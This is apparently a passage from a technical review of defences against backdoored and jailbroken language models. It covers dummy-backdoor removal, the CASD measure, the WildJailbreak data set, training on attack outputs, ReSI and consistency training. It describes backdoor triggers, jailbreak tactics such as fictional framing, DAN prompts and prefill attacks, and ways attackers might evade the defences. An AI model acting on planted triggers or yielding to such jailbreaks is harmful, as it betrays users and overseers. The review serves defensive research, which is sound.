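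Kim and Lee found the two main directions in which the attacker's trigger moves Llama2's final vectors, and measured how much of the planted triggers' effect lies along them. The share was 30% for insults and 38% for refusals, against less than 0.1% for random directions. But random directions are a weak baseline. With the rare-word insult backdoor, the share was 43% for the planted triggers and 47% for "zxfv", a meaningless, unplanted string, so much of the overlap may come from putting any strange string in a prompt. When the attacker's trigger was a sentence structure or a writing style, the planted triggers overlapped more than a harmless paraphrase.

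### A dummy backdoor with the same aim

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants but not the trigger. In their main experiments, the hidden backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. A defender who has received such a model does the following:

1. Train it to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic". Include harmful requests without that word, paired with refusals, so that the model keeps refusing them.
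2. Train it to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

A developer who suspects the data rather than the model can mix the "BadMagic" examples into the fine-tuning data, then carry out the second step. Both versions worked in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The hidden triggers were a long random string, Shakespearean style and a question structure. For a defender who receives a poisoned model, attack success rates fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The process took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

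This table compares it with other repairs of the Llama model. "Plain refusals" means training on harmful requests without any trigger, paired with refusals.

| Hidden trigger | No repair | Plain refusals | BEEAR | CROW | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 76% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 91% | 7% |
| Question structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 77% | 2% |

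CROW, the method that makes each layer change less, had done far better in its own paper, where the backdoors caused hostile answers or refusals. BEEAR reached 8%, but it also lowered the quality of the model's ordinary answers from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. With the dummy backdoor, quality hardly changed in Llama and Qwen, and fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 in Mistral.

The repaired models also refused harmful requests more often when there was no trigger, so the second step may simply make a model refuse more. Two further tests count against this explanation, because the right answer in them was not a refusal. When both backdoors made Mistral insult the user, the hidden one's success rate fell from at least 96% to at most 3%. When both made Llama get school mathematics problems wrong, its accuracy with the hidden trigger rose from 2% to 70.5%. Over-refusal could still be a problem in the main experiments,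 since the second step contains only refusals and nobody tested the models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The defender may not need to plant anything. One variation used biblical style as the dummy trigger. Before the planting, the poisoned models already failed to refuse 72% to 86% of harmful requests in that style, though no one had trained them to react to it. Apparently the style either worked as a jailbreak or garbled the requests so that the replies contained no standard refusal phrase. Training the models to refuse such requests might have weakened the hidden backdoor without planting a trigger first.

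Training a model to refuse requests that contain "BadMagic", without first planting it as a trigger, would show whether the planting is necessary. Iwahana and colleagues didn't include this comparison, and Kim and Lee didn't test an equivalent with their random words. If refusal training alone worked as well, the defence would be simpler and safer, since the defender would never have to teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

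### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger and colleagues studied more directly whether removing one backdoor also removes others. The backdoor about Bob was one of eight, grouped into four pairs. One pair switches the text to French or German, another makes it positive or negative, a third produces a fixed sentence about Bob or Alice, and the fourth puts everything in capitals or lower case. Each backdoor has its own trigger of three rare words.

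The experiments covered six models: two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen3 and the French-English family Gaperon. Each Llama and Qwen model received all eight backdoors in a single run, and every removal run started from that poisoned model. In each removal run, 1% of the web passages contained one of the triggers followed by the passage's original text, and the rest were unchanged. Each run had 20 steps of 1,024 examples, so about 200 of some 20,000 passages contained a trigger. The original text serves as the clean answer, so no model has to generate one.

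To test a backdoor, the researchers put its trigger after 1,000 new passages and checked the next 25 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, which may not be surprising, but so did removing either of the case backdoors. Removing a language backdoor also suppressed the case backdoors. The control run, on web text without triggers, left all eight backdoors working, so the clean text alone did not cause the spread.

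The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. Bob and Alice still appeared almost every time after backdoors from the other classes were removed. Removing Bob or Alice had some effect on other classes but left French nearly unchanged, and removing one did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a general behaviour does. Another possibility is that the language and case backdoors change how the model writes a continuation, while the fixed sentence replaces it altogether.

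This uneven pattern is evidence that the model did more than learn to ignore three odd words in a row. All eight triggers look alike, so learning this alone should have removed all eight backdoors. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of learning may still explain part of the effect.

A higher learning rate made the removal spread further. So did a larger share of passages with the trigger, although each increase added less than the one before. Neither the planting nor the removal changed the models' scores much on three standard tests, compared with the control run.

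### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

To see why some removals spread and others don't, Bouger and colleagues compare how much each removal changes a model's attention heads and the MLP blocks that process each token separately. They call the measure the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD).

Take the French backdoor as the one of interest. The researchers give the model passages that end with the French trigger, before and after a removal, and record each part's output vector at the last token. The shift of a part is

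1 − cos(h_before, h_after)

averaged over the passages. It is zero if the direction of the output hasn't changed. Every removal then has a list of shifts, one for each part. The list from the French backdoor's own removal is the reference, and the CASD of any other removal is the sum of the absolute differences from it.

Here is an invented example with three parts. All the shifts are for passages that end with the French trigger.

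| Part | Removing French | Removing German | Removing Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Attention head 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| MLP block | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The CASD is 0.05 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.10 for removing German and 0.28 + 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.52 for removing Bob. A model with no removal training has shifts of zero, so its CASD is 0.55. Removing German has therefore brought this model most of the way to one without the French backdoor, while removing Bob has barely brought it closer.

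Real models have many more parts, so the distances are larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that suppressed French were the ones that ended with a CASD below 300. The attack success rate stayed high until the distance reached a critical point, then dropped sharply. Merging a poisoned model with a clean one may rely on a similar threshold.

Across the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. In Gaperon it was about 0.7. There was no correlation for a few backdoors that the smaller models had learned only weakly.

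These figures describe the spread well but explain less than Bouger and colleagues suggest. Once a removal has stopped the model from switching to French, its internal activity after the French trigger will resemble that of a model without the French backdoor. A low CASD could therefore be either a cause or a result of the suppression. CASD also measures only how far each output has turned, not in which direction, so two quite different changes can have a CASD of zero.

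A defender also cannot use CASD to check for a hidden backdoor, because calculating it requires the backdoor's trigger and a model with that backdoor already removed.

### How alike the two backdoors have to be

The planted trigger can look quite different from the unknown one. "BadMagic" worked against triggers based on Shakespearean style and a question structure, and Kim and Lee's two-letter words worked against a trigger based on GPT-4o's way of rewording a prompt. The main evidence against this comes from a test in which Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak result to the choice of pair, since the French and case backdoors affect each other more strongly.

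The backdoors' behavior seems to matter more. Iwahana and colleagues took models with a hidden backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests, and planted a dummy backdoor that makes them insult the user. Removing the dummy lowered the hidden backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but left it at about 83% in Mistral. The overlap that Kim and colleagues found between insult backdoors and refusals was evidently not enough to remove the hidden backdoor.

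This appears to conflict with Kim and Lee, whose random words resemble neither insults nor refusals. But their attacks and their 128 repair examples all used ordinary requests. The insult dummy in the failed test also used ordinary requests, so removing it did not train the model to refuse harmful ones. Planting random words in harmful requests, then training the model to refuse those requests, would show whether the dummy has to match the attack's behaviour or only its kind of prompt.

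Removing one backdoor can weaken another even when the two were planted at different stages of training. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both early ones, and removing either early one weakened the lower-case one. This is the closest anyone has come to a realistic case in which the attacker poisons the pretraining data and the defender plants a trigger afterwards. But it covers only one family of models, and the researchers knew which backdoors to look for.

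*Backdoor Collapse*, another 2026 paper, describes a method that also plants known backdoors in an already poisoned model. The paper reports that the known and unknown backdoors cluster together inside the model, and that fine-tuning on normal answers then lowers the average attack success rate to 4.4%.

Two triggers that lead to the same answer will probably produce similar activity inside the model, which could make unrelated backdoors look related. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that each trigger causes in the model's internal vectors. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1 between two triggers of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 between a word trigger and a style or sentence-structure trigger. They then looked for prompts where the two triggers led to clearly different answers, and the similarity stayed high. They also tried an automatically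 generated jailbreak that led to nearly the same answers as the triggers, and its internal effect resembled the triggers' effects less than they resembled each other. Matching outputs therefore don't seem to explain all of the similarity, but the two tests used only 4 and 16 prompts.

Other defences use planted backdoors only to learn what backdoors have in common. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim make several poisoned versions of a model, find the weight changes they share and suppress the parts of the model involved. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a similar method that builds a typical backdoor pattern from pairs of clean and poisoned models, then suppresses whatever matches it in the suspect model. Both methods still assume that the attacker's backdoor resembles the planted ones, although neither relies on the removal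 of one backdoor spreading to others.

An attacker can try to break that assumption. They could use a fixed sentence as the trigger, which resisted removal in every model that Bouger and colleagues tested, or design a backdoor whose internal effect is unlike that of common ones. Neither Bouger and colleagues nor Iwahana and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different aims when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. That may be sensible, but the failure with six triggers shows that adding more can backfire.

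All three studies that train the planted trigger away measured the hidden backdoor immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether it was removed or only suppressed. A defender also can't infer from success with the planted trigger that the hidden one has stopped working. When the two triggers were meant to produce different behaviors, the final Mistral model responded to the planted trigger with an insult only 0.5% of the time, but the hidden trigger still worked on 84% of harmful requests.

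## Large synthetic sets of jailbreak prompts and refusals

Defenders can find plenty of jailbreaks in some users' public chats, without having to search a model's weights for them. But jailbreaks vary widely, so training on a clean answer to one may do little against the next, as with triggers that change from prompt to prompt. The straightforward response is to generate a very large number of jailbreaks and pair each with a refusal.

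Until 2024, few people outside the big companies could train models on large sets of jailbreak prompts and refusals, because companies that published their models' weights kept the safety training data private and the public data sets contained few real jailbreaks. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere then released WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts with answers, described in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024).

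### From chat logs to training pairs

A jailbreak usually combines several tactics, such as putting a content warning in front of the request or wrapping it in a joke. The researchers collected tactics from real users and had language models recombine them:

1. **Collect.** They took chats that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They gave the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the 16,850 or so that drew a harmful answer.
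2. **Name the tactics.** They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then went through the whole collection, wrote out the plain request inside each prompt and listed its tactics, including new ones. This gave 105,000 examples, which reduced to about 5,700 distinct tactics after the researchers grouped similar definitions.
3. **Combine.** GPT-4 or the open model Mixtral received a plain harmful request with two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and rewrote the request using them.
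4. **Filter.** One classifier removed rewrites that had drifted off topic, and another removed those that no longer asked for anything very harmful.

The users' prompts contained about six tactics each, compared with about two in samples from three older safety data sets. The filters made the rewrites more efficient attacks, cutting the average number of attempts before a success against the small open model Vicuna from 3.6 to 2.5. The filters also matter for training, because a rewrite that has lost its harmful aim but is still paired with a refusal teaches a model to refuse harmless prompts.

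GPT-4 also wrote the plain harmful requests, in 13 categories of risk, and GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each. Every jailbreak then received the refusal written for the plain request inside it. GPT-3.5 therefore never had to resist the jailbreak itself, which it might well have failed to do. (A developer can also use the trained model's own refusal as the target.)

Two of the set's four types are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and GPT-3.5 answered these helpfully. A made-up request about a flatmate's messages shows how the four types relate.

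| Type | Pairs | Prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 50,050 | How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing? | A refusal that suggests talking to her |
| Harmful jailbreak | 82,728 | A request for a sitcom scene, opening with a content warning, in which a retired teacher explains how she secretly reads her flatmate's messages | The same refusal, word for word |
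| Plain lookalike | 50,050 | How can I stop my flatmate from reading my messages? | Advice on screen locks and notifications |
| Jailbreak-style lookalike | 78,706 | The same sitcom and content warning, but the teacher explains how she keeps her own messages private | The scene |

The sitcom appears with both a refusal and a helpful answer, so the model can't use it to choose between them. The choice has to depend on what the teacher would be explaining. The copied refusal reads a little oddly because it doesn't mention a sitcom.

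### Training on parts of the set

To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions with answers and 200,000 WildJailbreak pairs, 50,000 of each of four types. They first removed the refusals from the general data, because some of its answers refused a request and then fulfilled it. They also trained versions of the model on only some of the four types.

In this table, the plain harmful requests come from the HarmBench test and the plain lookalikes from XSTest. "DAN" is a collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts and similar jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. All figures are percentages.

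| Safety data | Plain harmful requests: attack success | WildJailbreak test prompts: attack success | DAN: attack success | Plain lookalikes refused | Jailbreak-style lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful types | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Both plain types | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
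| Both jailbreak-style types | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Plain harmful requests only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

Training a model to refuse plain harmful requests helped only slightly against WildJailbreak's own test jailbreaks. A model trained only on jailbreak-style prompts still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests, even though these might seem easier to refuse.

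Training on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks reduced over-refusal the most. Without them, a model trained on jailbreaks refused more than half of such prompts, apparently because it had learned to refuse based on the style itself.

These lookalikes also seem to have improved resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Adding them to the harmful jailbreaks cut the success rate of the DAN prompts from 44% to 16%, although every added example had a helpful answer. A model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can probably succeed in training by recognising WildJailbreak's style, which helps little against a DAN prompt. With lookalikes in the data, it would have to identify the harmful request, a skill that likely transfers better to other jailbreaks.

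The researchers call all four types indispensable, which is a slightly stronger claim than their results support. They tested no version that left out exactly one type, and the evidence is weakest for the plain lookalikes. Adding these to the plain harmful requests lowered refusals on XSTest from 10.4% to 6.4%, a drop of ten out of its 250 harmless prompts.

In the same test, a model trained on older public safety data had a 66% attack success rate on plain harmful requests, higher than a model trained with no safety data. Much of the older data came from collections that rank pairs of answers. The researchers suspect that the preferred answer was often only the less bad of the two, and so a poor target for supervised fine-tuning.

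More data helped, but with diminishing returns. With 150,000 general examples, adding only 2,000 WildJailbreak pairs made the model much safer. It took up to 60,000 pairs to raise the average of two rates, how often the model resisted harmful prompts and how often it answered harmless ones, above 95%. The full set hardly hurt general ability. In the main experiment, it raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10, and lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 75.9% to 74.6%.

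### The set in later open models

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. Developers of open models still use the prompts, often with new answers.

The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) recipe for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 combined WildJailbreak with two other safety sets. Removing the safety data lowered the 8B model's average score on safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills about the same. The developers removed all three sets together, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing WildJailbreak.

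*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the institute's next generation of models, including Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The Think models' supervised fine-tuning data had 2.3 million examples, of which about 40,000, or less than 2%, used WildJailbreak prompts. The developers reused Tülu 3's safety prompts but had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the safety average was 65.8 for the 7B model and 64.8 for the 32B model.

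These scores are much lower than Tülu 3's 93.1, although the two averages may cover different tests. The new answers may partly explain the gap. WildJailbreak's original method didn't show the jailbreak to the model that wrote the answers, whereas R1 presumably had to respond to the full jailbreak prompt. The developers list filters for problems such as unfinished reasoning and repetition, but none for harmful content. If a jailbreak worked on R1, the harmful answer could have become a training target. A 32B model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs scored 63.6 on the same safety tests, close to Olmo's 64.8, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

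The next stage, preference training, used 5,616 WildJailbreak prompts, each with a preferred answer from a 32B Qwen model and a rejected one from a 0.6B Qwen model. This barely changed the safety scores. Extra reinforcement learning produced a much larger gain, raising the 32B Olmo model's score from 68.8 to 83.6 in a version called Olmo 3.1. The prompts for that stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, so a model's safety can evidently change a great deal without new jailbreak pairs.

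Results from an outside test are more favourable to the fine-tuning stage. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests from SORRY-Bench to the 7B models at each training stage. The base model answered 39% of them unsafely. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9% for Think and 3.0% for Instruct, which answers without reasoning first. Preference training then raised both rates, and the finished models ended at 7.6% and 3.9%. Fine-tuning also teaches a base model to behave like an assistant, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the safety data.

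In an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team discarded WildJailbreak's answers. The 4B Qwen3 model instead wrote eight responses to each harmful prompt for use in reinforcement learning.

### Where the bad answers come from

Preference training needs a bad answer for each prompt as well as a good one, and a well-behaved model rarely produces bad answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) built multilingual safety data from templates but got no preference pair from most of its harmful prompts, because its fine-tuned model never complied with them. A second model with its safety training removed can supply the bad answers. In one experiment, *QA-LIGN* (2025) took the preferred answers to WildJailbreak prompts from Llama 3.1 and the rejected ones from an "uncensored" version of the same model.

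Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, turned an attack into a source of training data. Their method, Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection (RAAI), steers a model away from refusing while it writes its reply. For each of 2,000 harmful requests, they collected the normal refusal and the harmful answer that the attack produced. A safety classifier then discarded any pair in which the refusal wasn't safe or the other answer wasn't harmful. Training uses the harmful answers only as examples of what to avoid.

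The model learns from each pair by minimising

L = −log σ( (β/T) log p(y | x) − (β/T′) log p(y* | x) − γ )

Here y is the refusal, with T tokens, and y* is the harmful answer, with T′ tokens. The function σ is the one in Kim and Lee's loss, β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the refusal's score should exceed the harmful answer's. Dividing by length matters because refusals are short. For example, if a 20-token refusal has an average log-probability of −1 per token and a 300-token harmful answer has −0.5, the totals are −20 and −150. Without the division, the refusal would already score much higher, and the model would learn little. Per token, the harmful answer is more likely, so the loss pushes its probability down.

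Chae and colleagues trained a version of the Alpaca model and Mistral-7B this way. The rate of harmful answers, averaged over four test sets, fell from 37% to 8% for Alpaca and from 35% to 17% for Mistral. Scores on three standard exams changed by at most 0.2 points. The quality of the bad answers mattered, as Mistral's rate rose to 41% when they came from another attack, whose output was often cut off or ungrammatical.

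The test sets seem to consist mostly of plain harmful requests, so the results are better evidence about ordinary refusals than about jailbreaks. The tests wouldn't detect over-refusal either. Chae and colleagues left Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 out of the training experiment because those models already refused well, so it remains unclear how much the method adds to a model with good safety training.

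### Letting the model correct itself

A model can also write both answers without an attack on its decoding. Gallego (2024), in *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, had Mistral-7B answer a jailbreak prompt, criticise its answer as harmful or illegal, and rewrite it. Gallego then used the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. In a second version, Gallego first averaged Mistral's weights with those of Prometheus, a related model trained to judge answers, to improve the criticism.

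| Attack success rate | Mistral-7B | Mistral merged with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 91% | 88% |
| Rewritten answer | 79% | 21% |
| After training, familiar jailbreak templates | 2% | 2% |
| After training, new jailbreak templates | 6% | 2% |
| After training, a different kind of attack | 10% | 2% |

The training used only 468 attacked prompts. Training unmerged Mistral on its rewritten answers almost eliminated successful attacks, even though 79% of those answers were still unsafe. Preference training may need only a rewrite that is somewhat safer than the original. The Olmo 3 developers rely on the same principle when they pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's.

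Every training prompt contained a jailbreak and none was a harmless lookalike, so the model may instead have learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack, as the Llama models trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful types did. Gallego didn't test for this. The general exams compared the merged models with the originals before the preference training, so they don't show whether that training reduced general performance.

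### Choosing fewer jailbreaks

If many jailbreaks have the same effect on a model, a developer could save effort by training on a varied selection of them. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,494 jailbreaks from 32 papers and recorded an activation vector from a middle layer of Mistral-7B as it processed each one. Jailbreaks of supposedly different kinds often had similar vectors.

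The researchers therefore selected training examples one at a time, each time adding the jailbreak whose vector was farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set already chosen. After training the model, they counted how many of WildJailbreak's 2,000 harmful test prompts it refused outright.

| Jailbreaks in the training data | Chosen by the model's vectors | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 refusals | 125 refusals |
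| 60 | 388 | 376 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 |

The selected examples did better than random ones at every size and on a second test set, but never by more than two percentage points. Starting from 50 examples, adding ten random ones helped far more than careful selection did. Even with 100 selected jailbreaks, the model refused only a quarter of the test prompts, which supports the case for large sets.

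Kang and colleagues compared their method with choosing jailbreaks at random. They present it as better than choosing jailbreaks for varied wording, which may be true, but they should have compared it with that approach instead, since selecting by wording doesn't require access to the model's internal vectors.

### Attacks that are not in the set

WildJailbreak's test prompts worked only 1.7% of the time against the Llama model trained on all four types, but the DAN prompts still worked 14% of the time. The test prompts were produced by the same process as the training prompts, so the lower figure mostly measures resistance to prompts like those the model was trained on. The DAN prompts also resemble the training prompts in form, since each contains the whole attack in a single message.

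Newer attacks differ more from those in WildJailbreak. In H-CoT, the attacker interferes with a model's reasoning before it answers. In X-Teaming, several AI agents work together over a conversation to lead the model towards a harmful answer, changing their approach in response to its replies. WildJailbreak has no attacks of this second kind because its tactics came from single-message chats.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, tested four recent models on all three kinds of prompt. Against one of them, Safin-1, WildJailbreak attacks worked only 2% of the time, but H-CoT worked 82% of the time and X-Teaming 65%. After DeepSeek-V4-Flash was fine-tuned on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell to 1.7%, but X-Teaming still worked 57% of the time. A good score on a familiar set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model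 will resist a new kind of attack.

A fixed set also leaves different weaknesses in different models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same further training with Tülu 3's safety data, then tried more than 3,200 jailbreaks on each. The models came from 75 pretraining runs, with two models per run that differed only in the order of the later training examples.

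Every pair of models was compared on how often each jailbreak got past a refusal. The correlation was 0.98 between two versions from the same pretraining run. It was 0.81 between models pretrained on the same data with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, and 0.78 when the pretraining data differed as well.

The weaknesses still overlap a good deal. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data. But the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of such pairs. A developer who wants to fix a model's worst weaknesses can't rely on a list made for another model, even one with nearly the same training. All these models had at most a billion parameters, and the pattern may be weaker or stronger in larger ones.

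### Refreshing the set

The natural reply is to keep adding attacks that work on the current model. Zheng and colleagues automate this in ReSI, short for recursive safety improvement. It starts from WildJailbreak's training prompts and repeats three steps:

1. Three automated attack methods target the current model, and the system keeps the successful attacks.
2. An AI research agent runs small trials to find promising combinations of attacks and training methods.
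3. The best combinations get full training runs. The agent can add harmless lookalikes if the model refuses too much, or general tasks if it gets worse at following instructions.

The safest resulting model becomes the next target if it still answers harmless requests and follows instructions about as well as the original. The process stops when no candidate meets these conditions. Training does not use the H-CoT or X-Teaming attacks, so both test whether the improvement carries over to new attacks. The figures show each model before and after training.

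| Model | WildJailbreak: attack success | H-CoT: attack success | X-Teaming: attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11% → 0.5% | 72% → 4% | 81% → 17% | 96% → 99% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85% → 3% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 28% | 96% → 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35% → 0.7% | 100% → 0% | 99% → 38% | 96% → 98% |
| Safin-1 | 2% → 0.4% | 82% → 6% | 65% → 43% | 88% → 86% |

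These are large improvements against attacks that the training data didn't contain. For comparison, X-Teaming succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of four leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested. Over-refusal changed little, and the trained models mostly kept their general ability, although Ministral lost five points on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

It is less clear that refreshing the set caused the improvement, because ReSI also searches for the best training method and can follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues didn't separate the two effects by applying the same search to a fixed set of jailbreaks. Safin-1 went through only one successful round, so its gains can't have come from repeated refreshing. On Qwen, a rival method that trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other did just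 as well on X-Teaming, but it left H-CoT at 32% and made the model refuse harmless prompts more often.

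## Training a model to answer a jailbreak as it answers the bare request

WildJailbreak's refusals came from GPT-3.5, but a developer can often get refusals from the model being trained, since it usually refuses harmful requests when they are asked plainly. In consistency training, the model answers the bare request and then learns to give the same answer when jailbreak text surrounds it, so nobody has to write refusals. When the developer changes the guidelines and the model learns them, the next answers it generates follow the new version.

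James Chua and colleagues devised the method in 2024 to stop models from adopting a user's mistaken opinions. They named it bias-augmented consistency training, though answer-matching is a plainer name. Irpan and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks and also introduced activation consistency training, or activation-matching, which matches the model's internal vectors instead of its words.

### Matching the answers

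Answer-matching is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on clean-answer pairs. Irpan and colleagues built and used the pairs as follows:

1. Take harmful requests from HarmBench and put each into several jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a role, some add text before or after the request, and some hide it in a long list of harmless requests.
2. Have the current model answer each request both with and without the jailbreak.
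3. Keep only the cases where the model refuses the bare request but complies with the jailbreak.
4. Fine-tune the model for one pass over these cases, with the jailbreak as the prompt and the model's own refusal as the target.

The third step is the filter that left 830 to 1,330 examples. It also drops jailbreaks that the model already refuses, because the model would learn little from them.

The researchers tried several learning rates for each model and kept the run that best balanced resisting HarmBench jailbreaks with answering harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones. The training data had no harmless prompts, so nothing in the data discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests.

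### Matching the activations

Activation-matching came from a test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Irpan and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. While it read each question, they replaced its internal vectors with those it produced for the same question without the suggestion. This increased how often the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%. Replacing the vectors at only one layer increased it to 65%.

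Nobody can do this for real jailbreaks, because it requires knowing the bare request inside each one. Activation-matching instead trains the model to produce the right vectors by itself. If x is the bare request and j(x) is the same request in a jailbreak, the loss is the average over layers and matching tokens of

‖ h(j(x)) − h₀(x) ‖²

Here h is a token's vector in the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding vector in the original model, which stays fixed. The loss is zero when the model processes those tokens as if the jailbreak text weren't there. The method doesn't use any answers.

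The loss covers only the ending that the two prompts share. A language model processes text from left to right, so tokens before the jailbreak text already have the same vectors in both prompts. The jailbreak text has no counterpart in the bare request. The shared ending comes after the jailbreak text, so its vectors can carry the jailbreak's influence into the answer. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching at every position, but training became unstable.

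If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt. Activation-matching still helped against such jailbreaks, but less.

Matching the prompt's vectors can't help when the attack comes after the prompt. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that the prompt's vectors are then identical with and without the attack, so there is no difference for the training to remove. A form of answer-matching, with some ordinary refusals added to the training, did work. Before training, prefills raised the rate of harmful compliance by an average of 44 percentage points across two models, and afterwards they didn't raise it at all.

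### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The largest model Irpan and colleagues trained was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off. They measured attack success on ClearHarm and WildguardTest, two sets of jailbreak prompts, and over-refusal on harmless prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones. For preference training, they used the model's refusal as the preferred answer and its reply to the jailbreak as the rejected one.

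| Training | ClearHarm: attack success | WildguardTest: attack success | XSTest lookalikes answered | WildJailbreak lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Answer-matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation-matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

Averaged over the two tests of each kind, the untrained model had an attack success rate of 57.5% and answered 93.8% of the lookalikes. After answer-matching, the attack success rate was 5.7% and the model answered 75.5% of the lookalikes. After activation-matching, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. Answer-matching therefore stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had worked, but it also raised the share of lookalikes the model refused from 6% to about 25%.

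Some of this over-refusal comes from how the researchers chose the final run, since other settings improved safety less but caused fewer wrongful refusals. They expect that adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data would fix the problem. The WildJailbreak experiments on Llama 2 support this, because training on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks almost eliminated refusals of such prompts.

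The two lookalike sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, so the apparent drawback of activation-matching may be due to chance. The judge model also checked only whether Gemini answered, not how well.

Activation-matching did much better on the older Gemma 2 models. In the 27B version, it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71% to 14% without increasing refusals of lookalikes. On the two Gemma 3 models, more than half of these attacks still worked afterwards. The reason for the difference is unclear.

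The two methods also seem to change a model differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match answers, its activations for the two prompts moved further apart. Training it to match activations barely made the target answers more likely. Gemini was also more likely after activation-matching than after answer-matching to play along with a jailbreak without giving the harmful information. Using both methods together gave almost the same results as answer-matching alone, perhaps because the activation loss had a very small weight.

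### A retest that found almost no effect

Gautam and colleagues got a very different result when they tried answer-matching on five open models. The average attack success rate rose from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm, stayed at 23% on a second test, and rose from 23% to 25% on held-out WildJailbreak requests.

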